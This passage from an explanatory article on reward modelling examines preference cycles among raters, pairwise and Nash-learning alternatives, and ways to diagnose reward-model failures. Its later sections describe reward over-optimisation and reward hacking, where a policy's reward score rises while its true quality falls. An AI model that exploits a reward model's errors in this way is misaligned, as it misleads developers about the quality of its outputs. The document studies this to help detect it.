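Here $\bar p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first output of a pair, and $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that have the same representation. $\Delta r$ is the gap between the two scores, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

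Suppose the representation records only whether a recipe contains vegetables, and the quick and healthy recipes do. These two then look identical. Against the cheap recipe, the quick one wins two thirds of the time and the healthy one wins one third, so on average they win half. Every $\tilde p$ is therefore 50%, which equal scores match exactly. The disagreement term is 0, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 counts as lost information. If the representation also records the price, it distinguishes all three recipes, so the lost information falls to 0 and the disagreement term rises to 0.057.

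As the representation keeps more distinctions, the lost information tends to fall. But some of the added distinctions may belong to cycles, which no score can fit, so the disagreement can rise. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the lost information and the disagreement, and show that the same split applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

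Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated raters and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbots' answers). They represented the real items with pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the lost information fell and the disagreement rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that both very small and very large representations can be a poor choice.

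The split itself doesn't support that conclusion. If a richer representation keeps every distinction the poorer one made, a reward can still assign the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. In the recipe example, it stays at 0.057. A minimum at an intermediate size must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting, limits on the scores, or representations that drop old distinctions as they add new ones. A coarser representation can hide a cycle from the developers without making the raters agree.

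Dong and colleagues also studied repeated training, which alternates between refitting the reward model and shifting the language model's outputs towards higher scores. Over ten rounds with simulated raters, the total excess loss rose. They prove that this process can settle only when every output the model still writes gets the same score. Ordinary RLHF can settle while the scores still differ, because it penalizes drift from a fixed starting model and their update does not.

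### How common cycles are

If three raters each rank three outputs at random, their preferences form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Adding raters raises the chance to at most about 8.8%. Adding outputs raises it much more. If we divide 150 outputs into 50 sets of three, each set has its own 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 94%.

Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of outputs grows. The number of raters is fixed in the theorem, although Dong and colleagues cite it as a result about a growing pool of raters.

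The theorem also covers raters who don't choose at random. Each output $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining outputs with probabilities proportional to their weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. But in this model, the chance that a rater puts output $i$ above output $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

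which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $\log\lambda_i$. The population as a whole therefore has an exact scalar reward. The cycles appear because a small panel of raters happens to produce the wrong majority on some close comparisons. If the weights all differ and the set of outputs stays the same, enough raters will make the cycles disappear. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majorities from small panels, but it gives little reason to think that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

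Liu and colleagues also estimated that about 6% of all mixtures of the six possible rankings of three outputs produce cycles. This estimate counts every mixture equally, but real populations may be concentrated among mixtures where cycles are more or less common.

Evidence from real comparisons is limited. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two chatbots, and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would explain. But the data combine votes from many raters on many prompts, which can create such a component even when every rater is consistent. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes large departures from transitivity as rare in competition data. In a model fitted to matches between characters in a fighting game, each character in the strongest cycle beat the next at least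 59% of the time. Such small cycles exist, but a single ranking predicts most matches well.

Some developers treat cycles as errors to remove. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes them to near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of raters with conflicting preferences. Its pipeline corrects comparisons, or gives them less weight, when they create cycles and contradict a reference reward model based on human judgements. The resulting labels agreed with human judgement on 93% of objective tasks and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone.

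Removing comparisons that contradict a reference model is sensible for near ties, where a few careless votes can reverse a majority. It is harder to justify when groups of raters have conflicting preferences. A scalar reference model can't represent a cycle, so it contradicts at least one comparison in every cycle, including the recipe cycle, where nobody made a mistake. Removing that comparison makes the raters look consistent by overruling the majority on it.

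AI models, rather than people, now often label the comparisons. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured how often the choices of 20 models formed cycles on one set of questions. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Some of the cycles came from models that favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without the six models that did this most strongly, the correlation was −0.60. A capable AI labeller may therefore produce data that a scalar reward fits well. But if the users themselves disagree, as in the recipe example, using a single consistent labeller removes their disagreement from the data without resolving it.

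### Scoring pairs instead of outputs

A pairwise preference model takes two outputs together and predicts which one raters will prefer. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to score each output separately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks. The number of model runs needed to compare $K$ outputs grows with $K^2$, so 64 outputs need 2,016 comparisons instead of 64 scores. The prediction also depends on which output comes first, and shuffling the order in training only partly corrects this.

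Their alternative gives each output a short list of numbers and calculates preferences from those. In the simplest version, an output is an arrow in the plane, with coordinates $(a,b)$. The log-odds that output $i$ beats output $j$ are

$$s(i\succ j)=a_ib_j-b_ia_j.$$

This is positive when arrow $j$ lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from arrow $i$. If the three recipes are arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, each one beats the next. With a length of about 0.89, each beats the next two thirds of the time. If every output has $b=1$, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The language model only has to process each output once.

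Two dimensions aren't always enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested sets of four outputs in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle because the fourth arrow can beat the other three only if those three lie within the same half-turn, and three arrows within a half-turn can't form a cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough dimensions can represent any pattern of preferences, but developers have to choose the number.

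Zhang and colleagues' model was almost perfectly accurate on constructed cyclic preferences, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench, but that benchmark has one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt, so the answers to a prompt cannot form a cycle. The gain on RewardBench probably comes from the model's greater flexibility.

Developers can also change what they ask raters. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* built its cycles by letting each output beat another on a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. Drago and colleagues propose letting raters answer that two outputs are incomparable. Raters with that option wouldn't have to produce such a cycle, but developers who use this method have to know the number of objectives in advance.

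### Nash learning from human feedback

A pairwise model doesn't say which output is best, so training needs a new objective. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two language models. Each tries to write outputs that raters prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

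$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In the recipe example, a model that always writes the quick recipe loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes the healthy recipe. Each of the other two recipes also loses to another recipe two thirds of the time. The solution is to write each recipe a third of the time, which wins half of all comparisons against any opponent.

A cycle doesn't always lead to a random policy, because if a fourth recipe beats each of the other three, the best policy always writes the fourth. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is a single output exactly when one output beats every other, again assuming no ties. In Xing's example, where A beats both B and C, Nash learning would always choose A, whereas a language model trained on the Bradley-Terry reward would favour B if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak enough.

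Liu and colleagues see random policies as a way to preserve minority preferences, because RLHF tends to make a model give everyone the same answer. But the randomness doesn't depend on who is asking, so someone who wants a quick recipe gets one only a third of the time. A model that asked about the user's priorities would do better.

Training is also harder than with a fixed reward, because the opponent changes. Raters prefer the healthy recipe to the quick one, the cheap one to the healthy one, and the quick one to the cheap one, so a model that always trains to beat its latest version can go round this loop indefinitely. The standard objective penalizes drifting from a reference model, which can dampen the cycling but can also shift the solution. Each update also needs comparisons between outputs, not just a score for each.

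### Telling the failures apart

Developers of a real reward model don't know in advance whether raters' preferences form a cycle. They see only that training isn't improving the language model as they hoped. The table shows the results that four measurements would give in three simple cases. The first measurement is the difference in loss between the reward model and a pairwise model trained on the same comparisons.

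| | Loss above the pairwise model's, with more data | Reward variance at the start | True quality with best-of-N, as N grows | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe cycle | Stays at 0.057 | 0 | No improvement | No improvement |
| Right ranking, compressed scores | Can fall to 0 with a better fit | Low | Keeps rising | Improves slowly |
| Too few comparisons | Falls | Low or high | Rises, then levels off or falls | Score rises, true quality can fall |

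#### A loss that stops falling

If a reward model's errors come from too little data or too small a model, increasing both should reduce them, but excess loss caused by a cycle will remain. Detecting that excess requires comparing the reward model's loss with the pairwise model's, because even a perfect reward model has some loss when raters disagree about close comparisons. In the recipe example, the pairwise model's loss would approach 0.637 while the reward model's stayed at 0.693.

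The test can miss a cycle. Suppose the dataset compares quick with cheap and cheap with healthy, but never healthy with quick. Scores of 1.39 for quick, 0.69 for cheap and 0 for healthy then fit the data perfectly. The reward model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer quick to healthy, but two thirds prefer healthy. A dataset with only one pair of outputs per prompt can't reveal any cycle among the answers to that prompt.

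Weak cycles also take many votes to detect. If each output beats the next 67% of the time, about 13 votes per pair are enough to put the sum of the log-odds two standard errors above 0, but if the rate is only 55%, it takes about 130.

Raters who favour whichever answer appears first can cause a false alarm, because a pairwise model can learn this habit and reach a lower loss than any scalar reward, even without a cycle. Developers can reduce this problem by showing each pair in both orders. If they find a real floor on the scalar reward's loss, they should check whether it disappears when the reward model also receives information about the rater. If it does, the cause is disagreement between groups whose preferences are each consistent.

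A low loss doesn't show that the reward is right, because a habit that all raters share, such as favouring short answers, produces no cyclic component.

#### Low variance, but a useful ranking

If the reward variance is low but best-of-N selection improves true quality, the reward ranks outputs usefully, but its scores are too close together for a model to learn from them quickly. The compressed reward for article summaries would pass this test. The three recipe scores would fail it because they are equal, so best-of-N would have no basis for choosing among the recipes.

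Best-of-N rarely finds outputs that the model hardly ever writes, so a failed test doesn't rule out a teaching problem. Adding some good outputs from another source to the candidates would show whether the reward scores them above the worse ones.

A passed test isn't conclusive either, because a mediocre ranking can also improve on a random choice. Increasing $N$ helps distinguish a mediocre ranking from a correct one. True quality keeps rising or levels off if the ranking is correct, but it can fall if the ranking is flawed, because a larger $N$ gives more chances to find an output that the reward model overrates.

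Developers often measure quality by how frequently a model's outputs beat those of the starting model, and this measure can hide the cycle. If the starting model usually writes the quick recipe and sampling error has given the healthy one a slightly higher reward, best-of-N will choose the healthy recipe more often and win most comparisons. The result would look like a correct ranking with small gaps, although the preferences are cyclic and the gaps are noise.

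#### A rising score with falling quality

The clearest sign of misestimation is that a language model's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised outputs against those smaller models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and then declined. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation.

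Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the reward implicit in DPO departs from what people want when training moves the model far from its starting point. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found higher gold scores with larger reward models, while the language model's size had only a weak effect across the two sizes they tested. In later experiments with DPO and related methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

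Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is familiar from best-of-N: the highest of $N$ random draws is about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and choosing it costs a divergence of about $\log N-1$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, the data can't support any further improvement.

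An experiment tested the effect of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, the peak gold reward was found by choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward models, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A formula based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas. Under either one, the peak rises slowly with more data. If every output is relevant, 500 times as many comparisons raise the theoretical limit by less than 40%.

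This theory explains why improvement stops, but not why quality falls. If each score were the best estimate that the data allow, an output's average true reward would equal its score, and choosing outputs with higher scores would never lower quality on average. Quality can fall on average only if some scores are higher than the evidence supports.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives a small example with three possible outputs. The worst output has the least reliable score estimate, so it often appears to be the best. Training on the estimates left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time. Penalising changes that relied on uncertain scores reduced this to 0.15%, but the policy may also gain less when the estimates are right.

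In a test to measure uncertainty, ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave one answer widely different scores. Comparing these scores exaggerates their disagreement if the models differ only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect their preferences. It would be fairer to compare the score gaps between two answers to the same prompt. The method also can't detect errors that all ten models share, such as those learned from a habit of the raters who labelled the data.

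The test can also fail because some judge has to measure true quality, and that judge may share the reward model's errors. If both overrate confident answers, both scores will rise while the answers get worse. A faulty judge can also make a good reward model look bad. The experiments with gold models avoid these problems only by defining true quality as the gold model's score. Even if true quality doesn't fall, a large rise in the reward model's score can be misleading, as it was with RM-Gemma-2B.

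A preference cycle can produce the same pattern when developers retrain the reward model between rounds. Suppose a language model starts by writing quick recipes. In the first round, raters compare quick recipes with healthy ones, two thirds prefer healthy, and the language model switches to healthy recipes. In the second, raters compare healthy recipes with cheap ones, two thirds prefer cheap, and the language model switches again. The score rises in both rounds, and each reward model correctly predicts the comparisons it was trained on. But two thirds of the raters prefer the original quick recipe to the final cheap one.
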